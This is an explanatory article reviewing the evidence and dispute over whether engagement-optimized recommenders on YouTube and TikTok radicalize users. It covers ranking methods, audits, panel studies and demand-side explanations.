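# Do engagement-optimized recommenders radicalize users? The evidence and the dispute

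## How engagement-based recommendation works and how the dispute began

A recommender is the software that selects and orders the content a platform shows each user. YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and other large platforms rank content largely by the engagement they predict it will get, meaning clicks, watch time, replies, shares and other measurable behaviour. Since about 2018, critics have argued that this ranking leads users toward extreme political material and radicalizes some of them. A person is radicalized when their beliefs, feelings or actions move toward justifying conflict between groups.

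Most of the research concerns YouTube, which reached 81% of American adults in 2021, according to Brookings, a think tank. Researchers who use automated tools to follow its recommendations have reported paths to extreme videos, but studies of real people's browsing have found that most viewing of such videos comes from people who already seek them out. Critics generally describe the problem as blind optimization, in which the recommender selects videos by a measured score and no person or system intends the resulting harm. Few accuse the company of wanting to make extremists.

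### How the ranking works

In 2010 YouTube relied on collaborative filtering, which means recommending what similar users have watched. If many people who watched video A also watched video B, the site suggested B to others who had watched A. According to a magazine history on VideoNuze, the system also favoured videos that already had many views, so a few hits crowded out lesser-known uploads.

Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, described a neural-network successor in a 2016 paper, which The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) summarizes. The system works in two stages. A candidate generator narrows millions of videos to a few hundred, using the user's watch history, searches, location and demographic details. A ranking model then scores each candidate on hundreds of features, and the user sees the highest-scoring videos.

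The 2016 score was roughly the expected watch time per impression, an impression being one showing of a video's thumbnail to one user. The engineers computed it with a variant of logistic regression. In its ordinary form the method estimates the odds of a click. They weighted each click by the time the user then spent watching, and gave each ignored impression a weight of one, so that the odds became:

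total watch time ÷ number of impressions without a click

Clicks are rare, so the divisor is close to the total number of impressions and the result is close to average watch time per impression. Suppose 1,000 people see a thumbnail, 50 click, and each watches for four minutes. The true average is 200/1,000, or 0.20 minutes, and the model's estimate is 200/950, or 0.21. If a rival video with a lurid thumbnail, also shown 1,000 times, draws 100 clicks but viewers leave after 30 seconds, its true average is 0.05 minutes. The lurid video would rank first by clicks but well below the other by watch time.

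*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later YouTube ranker that predicts several behaviours at once. For each candidate video, it estimates the chance of a click, the time spent, and the chance of a like or a dismissal. It then multiplies these predictions together, using weights that engineers tune by hand. Employees therefore decide which behaviours count and how heavily, although they don't pick the videos themselves.

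The model learns from logs of how users responded to earlier recommendations, which creates a feedback loop. As Zhao and his co-authors point out, a user may click a video only because it was at the top of the list, and a model that learns from that click will rank the video highly again. They added a component that estimates how much screen position contributed to a click, and called the wider problem an open question. The loop also makes it hard to measure demand, meaning what users would choose to watch given their own tastes and intentions, because the logs mix taste with the effects of past recommendations.

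It also matters how far into the future a ranker counts engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), a Google paper, describes YouTube's existing ranker as myopic because it scored each video by expected immediate engagement. The researchers tested a version on the live site that maximized total engagement over a period of days. It discounted engagement on a later visit by a factor of γ^((t₂−t₁)/c), where γ is a number below one, t₂−t₁ is the time between visits and c sets how quickly later engagement loses weight. A myopic ranker can score well only by matching a user's present tastes, but one with a longer horizon can also do so by changing what the user goes on to watch.

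Kevin Roose reported on a related system, Reinforce, in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Minmin Chen, a Google researcher, had told a conference that Reinforce raised views across the site by nearly 1% and could lead users "toward a different state" instead of offering them familiar content. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning, but said the technique was meant to offset a bias toward popular videos.

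The components have changed since. In *PLUM*, Yi, Baugher and colleagues (2025) adapted a large language model to generate the identifiers of candidate videos directly, in a framework built for launch to YouTube's billions of users. The order of operations has changed little. PPC Land reported that Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, told an interviewer in September 2026 that the system assembles a new ranking whenever a viewer opens the app, based on history, time of day and device.

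### From clicks to watch time to satisfaction

In August 2012 YouTube announced that its suggestions, which had rewarded videos that drew clicks, would now favour videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session. The company said it took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Watch time was thus a proxy for satisfaction, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its makers really want.

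Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the system, wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that the change immediately cut views by 20%. He conceded that the new proxy was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube responded by surveying viewers. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the company had changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. In the surveys, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime".

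Few people fill in surveys, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it had and uses it to predict everyone else's. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that survey responses are scarce across the field, and that most methods still rely on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline data. A satisfaction target therefore does not fully replace engagement, because for most viewers and videos the ranker uses an estimate of satisfaction that a model has inferred from behaviour.

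Goodrow himself raised another limit of satisfaction as a measure, which is that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube handles such cases by overriding the engagement and survey signals with classifiers that are trained on human raters' judgments and demote "borderline" content, a policy it applied widely from 2019. Beaupré said in 2026 that no single metric governs the ranking and that the weights vary by person, device and moment, but he gave no figures that would let an outsider check this.

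### Where recommendations appear

On YouTube, recommendations appear on the homepage and in the "Up Next" list, which sits beside the video on a computer and below it on a phone. With autoplay on, the top item starts by itself. In a continuous feed, such as TikTok's or YouTube's Shorts, the user swipes to the next video and decides only whether to keep watching. The amount of choice behind a "recommended view" therefore varies considerably.

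People also reach videos through search, the feed of channels they subscribe to, and links on other sites. Software also ranks search results, but in response to a user's query. Brookings says around 70% of YouTube views come from recommendations, and Roose wrote that recommendations account for more than 70% of time spent on the site. Goodrow, writing for the company, said only that they account for more viewing than either subscriptions or search.

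These routes overlap. According to Beaupré, people most often watch channels they subscribe to through the suggested list next to another video, and much less often through the subscriptions feed. When a subscriber to a far-right channel clicks its newest upload in that list, one researcher may count the view as a recommendation and another may count it as loyalty to the channel. YouTube's own statistics on borderline content often cover only recommendations of videos from channels the viewer does not subscribe to.

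### Four claims that often run together

The statement "YouTube radicalizes people" combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The recommender offers users extreme content.
- Users watch that content because the recommender offered it, and would otherwise have watched less of it.
- Watching it changes what they believe or feel.
- The changed beliefs lead some of them to act, in the worst case violently.

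Each claim can be true while the next is false. A sidebar may recommend extreme videos that almost nobody clicks, and a committed racist may watch hundreds of them without changing his mind.

Two popular metaphors add to the confusion. A filter bubble is a set of recommendations that mostly match what a user already watches. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme as the user follows it. A conservative who sees only mild conservative videos is in a filter bubble but not a rabbit hole.

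Researchers have three main ways to test these claims. One is the audit study, which queries the recommender according to fixed rules and records what it recommends, often using automated accounts that imitate users (sock puppets). Audits provide direct evidence of what the system recommends, but no evidence of what people would click.

In a panel study, researchers examine the browsing records of a sample of real people, including the page that led them to each video. The records show who watches extreme content and how they reach it, but researchers cannot easily separate these viewers' tastes from the influence of earlier recommendations.

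In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different feeds or recommendations and compare what they later watch or believe. Chance assignment makes this the best test of cause and effect, though only for the people, feeds and length of time the researchers chose.

None of these methods provides much evidence about violence, which is too rare to show up in samples of a few thousand people. Outsiders use audits largely because they have few other options. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a study of abortion videos, treats YouTube's system as a "black box" because external auditors can't see the full algorithm, the full set of videos, or users' responses.

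### How channels get their labels

Before counting extreme videos, researchers must decide which ones are extreme. They usually label whole channels, because there are far fewer channels than videos. They typically start with lists compiled by academics, journalists and watchdog groups, then assign each channel to a category after having people watch a sample of its videos.

Rebecca Lewis compiled one widely used list of political influencers in 2018 for Data & Society, a research institute. She mapped 65 influencers on 81 channels by their guest appearances on one another's shows, and argued that friendly interviews led audiences from moderate hosts to more radical guests. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube's secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) presented the report as support for the charge against YouTube, although Lewis studied the creators and their connections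 more than the ranking software.

The categories are not sharply defined. Roose describes the "alt-right" as a loose group of pro-Trump activists who expressed white nationalism through internet sarcasm, and the "alt-lite" as creators who were merely antiprogressive. "Far right" commonly covers white nationalists and people with similar views. "Alternative" tends to mean channels outside the mainstream media that discuss contentious subjects and may give extreme figures a platform. "Anti-woke" describes channels that mainly oppose progressive social-justice movements, and some of their hosts consider themselves liberals.

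Dave Rubin and Ben Shapiro, two popular hosts on the lists, objected to being included in Lewis's network. When the *Times* ran Roose's article with a collage of YouTubers, Rubin and another creator, Philip DeFranco, complained that it implied they radicalized people, as The Federalist's *'Radicalized' YouTuber Article Shows A New York Times Threatened By Conservative Competition* (2019) recounts. The disputed labels affect research findings as well as reputations, because a study that counts anti-woke channels as extreme will find a much larger extreme audience than one that counts only white nationalists.

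### Chaslot, Tufekci and Roose

The accusation reached the public through a former employee, an essayist and a newspaper profile. Guillaume Chaslot, a French programmer, writes in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that he worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011, and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. Google dismissed him in 2013, citing performance, but Chaslot says the real reason was his campaign for more diverse recommendations. His inside knowledge predates both the neural networks and the satisfaction surveys, as YouTube told MIT Technology Review (2018).

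Chaslot's outside evidence is more recent and comes from a program he wrote in 2016. It searched for a term, opened a video from the results and followed the "up next" suggestions through several layers, thousands of times, with no viewing history. Paul Lewis used the results in a *Guardian* investigation of February 2018, which VideoNuze reproduces. Chaslot's database held more than 8,000 videos that YouTube had recommended on 12 dates before the 2016 US election, after equal numbers of searches for "Trump" and "Clinton". Lewis and a colleague watched 1,000 of the most recommended videos and judged that 551 favoured Trump, 92 favoured Clinton and the rest were neutral or off topic.

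YouTube rejected the method and replied that its recommendations reflected what people searched for, which videos existed and what viewers chose to watch. The reply has some merit because the count lacks a baseline. If uploaders had made six times as many pro-Trump videos, an unbiased recommender could have produced the same ratio. Lewis answered that what people choose to watch depends in part on what YouTube shows them, a feedback loop that Google's own engineers described a year later. Google also told The Next Web (2019) that it could not reproduce most of Chaslot's findings. Chaslot responded that the company could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends.

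Gary Franchi, whose channel had broadcast a video containing a fabricated rape allegation against Bill Clinton, gave Lewis his private traffic data. The video drew 2.4 million views in the month before the election, and recommendations were the largest source. A crawler cannot show that people watched a video after YouTube suggested it, but these data do. They cannot tell us how many would have found the video anyway.

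The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of the charge in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018). After she watched Trump rallies for an article, YouTube began to suggest and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon recommended left-leaning conspiracy theories. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. She blamed the combination of machine learning and a business that sells attention to advertisers, not a plot by engineers. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. Diners' tastes adjust, they want more of it, and the managers say they are only giving people what they want.

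Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called Tufekci's test unscientific but noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had reached similar conclusions. The *Journal* had Chaslot's help, so the two were not fully independent of the earlier work. Tufekci's observations are evidence of what the recommender offers. The word "radicalizer" also implies that viewers' tastes change in response, which was a hypothesis, and she had no data on other viewers.

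Roose's June 2019 profile described one user, Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout from West Virginia. Cain said it began at the end of 2014, when the site recommended self-help advice from Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian broadcaster with an antifeminist agenda. Over the next two years Cain moved on to dozens of right-wing creators, and after the 2016 election to openly white nationalist channels. He gave Roose a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, which shows that he watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, more than double the 2015 number. Cain said he never accepted Holocaust denial or the call for a white ethnostate, but he came to call himself a traditional conservative and fought with his liberal friends.

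This is evidence that one man's beliefs changed while he watched, which neither Chaslot nor Tufekci could offer. It is weaker evidence of what caused the change. The log begins in 2015, so only Cain's memory supports his account of the recommendation that started the story. The log also lists only his videos and searches, not what else YouTube offered him. The Molyneux video shows a problem with labeling whole channels, since a study that classed his channel as far right would count self-improvement advice as far-right viewing. In 2018, YouTube began recommending Cain videos by left-wing creators who copied the style of the right. He found them persuasive and started his own channel to argue against the far right.

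YouTube officials told Roose that internal tests had found that people who watched an extreme video received, on average, more moderate recommendations afterwards. They declined to share the data.

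## The case that recommendations lead toward extreme content

Chaslot's crawler, Tufekci's accounts and Caleb Cain's viewing log each covered a small part of YouTube. Academic researchers have followed its recommendations on a far larger scale, and most of their early studies supported the critics. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) screened 1,187 studies and kept 23 that tested whether YouTube's recommender leads to what it called problematic content. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it.

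That count overstates the support for a rabbit hole. The 23 studies covered anti-vaccine videos, pseudoscience and videos unsafe for children as well as political extremism, and the reviewers assumed that all were of equal quality. They also held the recommender responsible when it followed one problematic video with another, which could happen in a filter bubble without the videos becoming more extreme. Only four studies allowed for personalization by giving their accounts a search and viewing history.

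Audits also leave out users' choices. For any one recommendation:

chance of watching an extreme video = chance that the recommender offers one × chance that the user accepts it

An audit estimates what the recommender suggests, but it replaces users' choices with a rule, such as "always play the top suggestion". If an audit finds that 4% of simulated users reach an extreme channel, then 4% of people who followed the same rule from the same starting points could expect to reach one. People who choose for themselves may reach one more or less often.

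### Commenters and random walks

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, studied both the audience and the recommender. They collected 72 million comments by nearly six million users on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They classed 84 channels as alt-right, 112 as alt-lite and 85 as part of the "Intellectual Dark Web", a name for academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The other 68 were media channels, included for comparison. The researchers used the alt-right label only for the most extreme channels and treated commenting on them as a sign of radicalization.

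The researchers first identified users who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in a given period, then checked whether those users later commented on alt-right channels. About 1.25 million users fit that description in 2017. Of those the researchers could still follow in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000, commented on at least one alt-right video. Users who had commented only on the media channels were less likely to do so. In the more recent groups, about 4% of them later commented on one or two alt-right videos and under 1% on three or more, compared with roughly 8% and 3–4% of users who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos.

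The earlier comments of the alt-right audience show a similar pattern. Around 40% of the people who commented on alt-right channels in 2018 had previously commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels, while no more than 6% came from the media group.

This is good evidence that some of the audience moved from milder to more extreme channels, though the 12% figure leaves out everyone who stopped commenting on the channels in the sample. The 60,000 people are about 5% of the whole 2017 group. In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) object that very few viewers comment, citing a video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson with 4.7 million views and only ten thousand comments. They add that some people comment to provoke. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked for this by reading 900 randomly chosen comments, and only five criticized the video they were posted on.

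The comments cannot show why people moved. A viewer may have followed a recommendation, a favourite host to a guest's channel, or a link from another site. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into the causes.

To examine the recommender itself, the researchers collected about 2.5 million video recommendations and 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019. Video recommendations appear on a video's page, and the channel recommendations came from a list of related channels on each channel's page.

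They turned each set into a network of channels and simulated a user taking a five-step random walk through it. Each walk started at a random channel, with popular channels more likely to be picked. At each step, the user moved to another channel with a probability equal to that channel's share of the current channel's recommendations. If 10 of channel A's 100 recommendations pointed to channel B, the chance of moving from A to B was 10%. The researchers ran 10,000 walks from each type of starting channel and calculated reachability, the share of walks that had visited at least one channel of a given type by a given step.

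| Start of walk | Type of channel reached within five steps | Through channel recommendations | Through video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | about 4% | about 0.05% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | about 25% | about 7% |
| Media | Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | about 4.5% |
| Media | Alt-lite | just under 1% | about 1.5% |

About one in 25 walks that started from an alt-lite channel reached the alt-right through channel recommendations, compared with about one in 2,000 through video recommendations. The case for a path to the alt-right therefore rests almost entirely on channel recommendations, which viewers saw only if they opened a channel's page. In both networks, walks from the Intellectual Dark Web reached the alt-lite much more often than walks from the alt-lite reached the alt-right.

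Ribeiro and colleagues give more weight to the channel results because that simulation was more realistic. A walk through the channel network ended when it left the sample. In the video network, more than three quarters of recommendations led to channels outside the sample, and the simulated user could not follow them. This probably inflates the video figures, unless many of the outside channels were extreme.

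They also point out that a small percentage of a very large audience can still be a lot of people. But their crawlers never logged in to an account, so the walks don't show what YouTube would have recommended to someone who had spent months watching alt-lite videos.

### What YouTube recommends to a new visitor

Ledwich and Zaitsev also collected recommendations without a viewing history, and came to the opposite conclusion. They labelled 816 political channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers, and recorded the recommendations on their videos every day. Only YouTube knows how many people see each recommendation, so they estimated it:

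impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The estimate multiplies views by ten to count the top ten suggestions next to each video. If channel A has 100,000 views a day and 5% of its recommendations point to channel B, then B gets an estimated 50,000 impressions a day from A (100,000 × 10 × 5%).

By this measure, the recommender favoured large mainstream outlets. Of the recommendations on centre-left mainstream channels, 51% led to channels of the same type, 18% to the partisan left and 11% to the partisan right. Both partisan groups also consisted mainly of mainstream outlets, including CNN and Fox News. White nationalist and conspiracy channels gained almost nothing from recommendations, and most recommendations shown to their viewers led to the larger partisan and mainstream groups. The recommender also disadvantaged independent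 left-wing creators. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann replied that the data describe only people new to the platform. Ledwich and Zaitsev had said their main limitation was collecting recommendations without logging in, but thought it unlikely that YouTube would use very different criteria for logged-in users. McCann pointed out that the Google paper they cite for this describes a system that uses each person's watch history. The objection is serious because critics mainly worry about what happens after someone has watched a few extreme videos. It applies equally to the random walks of Ribeiro and colleagues.

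The two audits differ more in how they describe their findings than in the findings themselves. Both found that video recommendations almost never led a visitor without a viewing history from a milder channel to a white nationalist one. Ribeiro and colleagues did find such a path through channel recommendations, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not study.

However, new visitors do not always get mainstream recommendations. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues ran more than 12,000 automated sessions on YouTube in the three months before the first round of the 2022 French presidential election. Each session started in a fresh browser with no history, opened a random video from the French "National News" section and let autoplay choose the next four. The bots recorded 1.31 million recommendations.

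The researchers then labelled politicians' channels by party. Far-left figures accounted for 444,116 recommendations, far-right figures for 150,927, and the moderate left, centre and moderate right together for 1,415. The exact numbers may be unreliable, since the far-left total alone is larger than the paper's count for all YouTube-native creators, a group that should include these politicians. But the smaller samples in the paper's statistical models are just as lopsided.

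The imbalance was already present at the first step and grew only slightly as autoplay continued, so this is evidence that YouTube gave some content more prominence, not that it led viewers down a rabbit hole. Figeac and colleagues also recognize that they have no baseline for how much content each political group supplied. The 1,000 most frequently recommended sources, which they labelled, included only five moderate-left channels and two centrist ones. Moderate politicians may have made few videos for YouTube, or they may be missing from the list because YouTube seldom recommended them.

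The "far left" label also covers Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a candidate in that election. Recommending a candidate's videos during a campaign is very different from recommending white nationalist propaganda.

In the same sessions, autoplay in the French news section led steadily away from established journalism. Recommendations of television channels fell from about 96,000 at the first step to 74,000 at the fifth, and recommendations of newspapers fell from 24,000 to 8,000. Recommendations of YouTube-native creators rose from 51,000 to 65,000. Ledwich and Zaitsev had found the opposite on American political channels, where recommendations led toward institutional media.

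### Accounts with a political history

Some researchers gave their bots a history to answer the objection about anonymous accounts. In *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, Whittaker, Looney and colleagues (2021) set up three YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For a week the accounts only visited the homepage. Then one began watching seven far-right videos for every three apolitical ones, the second did the reverse, and the third still watched nothing.

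The researchers recorded the 18 recommendations on each homepage twice a day. Compared with the idle week and the idle account, YouTube promoted more extreme and fringe material to the account that mostly watched far-right content. They adapted the test for Reddit and for Gab, a social network that hosts far-right material, and found no such amplification on either.

The result shows that YouTube recommended more far-right videos to an account that had shown interest in them, but not how someone would develop that interest. It is also based on only one YouTube account per condition.

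Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 100 videos for 30 seconds apiece, all from one of five political categories that ran from very left to very right. To categorize the videos, the researchers looked at the people who had shared them on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those people followed:

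slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, the video's slant is +0.8. Videos at +0.6 or above count as very right, and those below −0.6 as very left.

Fifty minutes of viewing was enough to change the homepage. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the shares were lower, at 48% and 34%. Audits using accounts without a watch history could not have detected this personalization. Both groups also received some videos from the other side, with very-left accounts receiving more than very-right ones.

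Each sock puppet then played a video and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right recommendations was 37% higher at the end than at the start. Very-left accounts had no comparable increase. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose only from +0.77 to +0.79, and the equivalent figure for very-left accounts went from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues call these changes statistically significant but too small to matter much politically.

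However, the slant figures are not a very good test for a rabbit hole. Each average includes only videos from the account's own category, so the average for very-right accounts had to lie between +0.6 and +1, and no average could show a move from moderately right to very right. Slant also measures which side's supporters share a video, not how extreme its contents are, so a conspiracy video and a party's campaign advertisement could have the same score.

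The researchers therefore also counted recommendations of 4,150 "problematic" channels from lists that earlier studies had compiled. None had appeared in the training. Across all accounts, these channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. The share then fell, probably because fewer of the channels recommended further along the trail were on the lists.

Although such recommendations were a small share of the total, 36% of the sock puppets received at least one, which was possible because each account received about 80 recommendations along its trail.

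About 1.4% of the recommendations to very-right accounts over the whole trail led to problematic channels, the highest share of any group, compared with 1.0% for centrist accounts. By the end, 40% of very-right accounts had received at least one such recommendation, against 32% of centrist accounts. Right-wing viewing therefore increased the risk, but centrist accounts faced most of it too.

This is the strongest evidence from YouTube that following recommendations leads to channels a viewer did not ask for. How alarming it is depends on how the channels were labeled. The labels cover QAnon and white nationalist channels, but also socialists, religious conservatives and critics of social-justice activism. Haroon and colleagues took some of their labels from Ledwich and Zaitsev, who give Ben Shapiro as an example of a religious conservative. A recommendation of Shapiro's show therefore counts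 as much toward the 2.5% as one for a QAnon channel.

Haroon and colleagues also suspected that recommendations generally tilt to the right. They trained more than 30 accounts on a mix of 40% very-left, 40% very-right and 20% centrist videos, and the homepage recommendations leaned heavily to the right.

Manoel Ribeiro, who had led the 2019 audit, praised the scale and quality of this one but urged caution about the results. In *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023), he said that the sock puppets had no real histories and, unlike people, followed recommendations blindly. The audit may therefore overstate the typical user's exposure, if most people ignore recommendations of conspiracy channels, and understate the exposure of any few who click on them eagerly. Researchers have since modeled users who choose what to watch, and their results were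 quite different.

### Real people who click by a rule

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of artificial histories by recruiting real users for *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. In autumn 2020, 1,639 American YouTube users installed a browser plug-in that recorded their recommendations and logged in to their own accounts. The researchers randomly assigned each user one of 24 starting videos.

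Some participants then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most. The others had to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. The second group resembles an audit, except that YouTube was personalizing its recommendations for real people with years of viewing history. Comparing the two groups helps separate the recommender's influence from the user's.

Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants when they could choose what to click, but not when they had to follow fixed rules. On this evidence, mild political echo chambers on YouTube come mainly from what people click.

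Even under the fixed rules, the politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations in both groups, and the last two videos a person had watched mattered most. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", although they found no average movement toward the extremes, which the term usually implies. As people continued, the range of recommendations narrowed and moved toward moderately conservative videos, for Democrats and Republicans alike.

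An average could hide a small group of users who were recommended more extreme content. Brookings published the researchers' account of an earlier working paper, in which 527 users followed fixed rules to click through 20 steps of recommendations. For 14 of them, or about 3%, the recommendations ended up both unusually narrow and further left or right than 95% of all the recommendations in the study.

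Three percent of YouTube's users would be a great many people, but the threshold is relative. Every set of recommendations has an outermost 5%, whether or not it contains any extremists. The volunteers were also a convenience sample, so the figure can't be applied to all YouTube users.

In the earlier study, the researchers could not tell whether the move to the right happened because the recommender favours conservative videos or because YouTube has more of them. The published results cover one session per person in 2020, after YouTube had begun to demote borderline content, so they cannot rule out stronger effects in earlier years or over months of viewing.

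### Continuous feeds

All these YouTube audits tested lists of recommendations or autoplay. A continuous feed, such as TikTok's For You page, leaves the user less choice than a list. Whittaker and colleagues similarly distinguish platforms such as YouTube, where users can accept or ignore suggested items, from Facebook's News Feed, where they cannot.

Suppose one video in 20 is extreme. A YouTube viewer who sees all 20 in a list can read the titles and pick another video without watching the extreme one. TikTok starts playing each video before the user can reject it, so anyone who swipes through all 20 will see at least the opening of the extreme one. The recommender also uses how long the user waits before swiping as a signal, and it may not be able to distinguish shock from interest.

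Autoplay on YouTube has some of the same effect. Yesilada and Lewandowsky point out that it is on by default and not entirely simple to turn off.

For a feed, an audit's record of recommendations is closer to what a real user would see. The researcher still has to decide how long the bot watches each video and which ones it likes.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to a language model. They created 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States and ran them in September 2025 and January 2026. They gave most of the accounts an interest in one side of a single topic: US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory.

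Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 suitable videos, then scrolled through its feed for about an hour a day, for up to 15 days. The model read each video's description and a transcript of its audio. If the video matched the account's topic and side, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise the account skipped it after a second or two. Most accounts also watched and liked cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

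When accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a polarizing topic, cooking videos came to dominate the feed and the polarizing topic almost disappeared. Another 32 accounts, eight for each topic, started with the polarizing topic alone and watched cooking videos only when TikTok showed them. Over 15 days, the eight climate accounts received six videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the flat-earth accounts 735. Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of all three groups.

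The eight politics accounts received 5,117 political videos. Politics filled roughly 60–80% of their feeds within days and stayed at that level apart from a couple of brief dips. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains the difference, because hashtags about vaccines were also very popular on TikTok. The pattern would fit a policy of suppressing misinformation but not politics, though an outside audit cannot confirm that TikTok has such a policy.

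The politics accounts mostly received videos from their own side, and the balance between the sides did not shift over time. This is a strong filter bubble, but the audit did not measure whether the videos became more extreme. It counted an ordinary campaign clip the same as a far-right rant. The accounts also liked and bookmarked every video that matched their interests, which few people do.

Four other accounts watched and liked political videos from both sides. They received mostly left-leaning videos, and the share grew over time. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may partly explain this.

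According to Pecher and colleagues' summary of audits from the 2024 US presidential election, one audit found that TikTok pushed accounts toward right-leaning content even if they had started with left-leaning videos. Most of the skew came from videos attacking the other party, and left-leaning accounts received more content from the opposing side than right-leaning accounts did. Another study reported that TikTok's recommendations drifted toward far-right content that users had not actively sought, which is close to what Tufekci described on YouTube in 2018.

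Short-video feeds do not always move toward extreme content. Pecher and colleagues also cite an audit of YouTube Shorts that started with videos about Taiwan's presidential election and the South China Sea dispute, where the recommendations quickly turned to entertainment.

The Insider reports that 78% of TikTok's political recommendations in Germany featured content linked to the AfD, a far-right party. To judge whether TikTok amplified the party, we would need to compare that figure with a baseline, such as the AfD's share of all the political videos on TikTok or of the views they receive.

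The American audits used different methods at different times, so the shift from a rightward to a leftward tilt may not reflect a change in TikTok itself. If TikTok did change, the shift suggests that its recommender promotes whichever political videos are popular at the time rather than consistently favoring the right.

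## The case that users' own demand drives consumption

Some researchers think that most viewers of far-right videos already held far-right views or were open to them, and that YouTube only made the videos easier to find. Two large studies of real browsing support much of this account, although neither can show how the viewers first acquired their tastes.

### Supply and demand

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) explains the growth of far-right video through supply and demand. On the supply side, one person with a laptop camera and free software can sometimes make an hour of political video in an hour, whereas a television programme needs a large team. Creators can also earn a living without advertisers. Viewers pay them to read out messages during live streams, or donate monthly through sites such as Patreon, where Jordan Peterson once received more than $33,000 a month. Commentators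 whom no broadcaster would employ can therefore work on YouTube.

Munger and Phillips point to research on unemployment, social isolation and the loss of a sense of personal significance, which can all make people more receptive to the far right before they open YouTube. They also cite research on cable television, which found that many viewers used the wider choice of channels to avoid the news. A recommendation or a lurid title may get people to click on a video, but they stop watching if it doesn't interest them.

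Suppose a man already held white nationalist opinions in 2005. The closest match on television might have been Fox News, so he watched that. Ten years later he finds white nationalist channels on YouTube, perhaps with the recommender's help, and switches to them. His viewing has become far more extreme, but his opinions haven't changed, so the recommender did not create his taste for these channels. In a viewing log, he would look just like a moderate conservative whom YouTube had converted.

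Munger and Phillips checked whether the trends fit this account, using data on 35 right-wing channels from Rebecca Lewis's list, which they sorted into conservative, alt-lite and alt-right. Views of alt-lite and alt-right videos rose until 2016 and fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though these channels were uploading more. Views of the conservative channels continued to grow or levelled off. The decline began well before YouTube started to demote borderline content in January 2019, so the demotion policy cannot have caused it.

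Munger and Phillips suggest that much of the earlier far-right audience consisted of ordinary conservatives who had little else on YouTube close to their views, and who left when more mainstream conservatives began to make videos. Far-right viewership fell even as uploads rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the videos reliably converted people. But they present this explanation only as a hypothesis that fits the trends. They accept that recommendations may still have played a large role, and that YouTube may have changed its recommender in ways that hurt the far right before it announced any such policy.

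Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit of commenters, responded to an early draft in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019). He noted that YouTube had banned the alt-right channels that ranked first, third and fifth by views, and that some of this content had moved to other sites, which could explain part of the decline. However, a banned channel's videos disappear from YouTube's data for every year, so their absence would create a false decline only if the banned channels had been growing while the others shrank. A simpler explanation would be that fans followed banned hosts to other sites.

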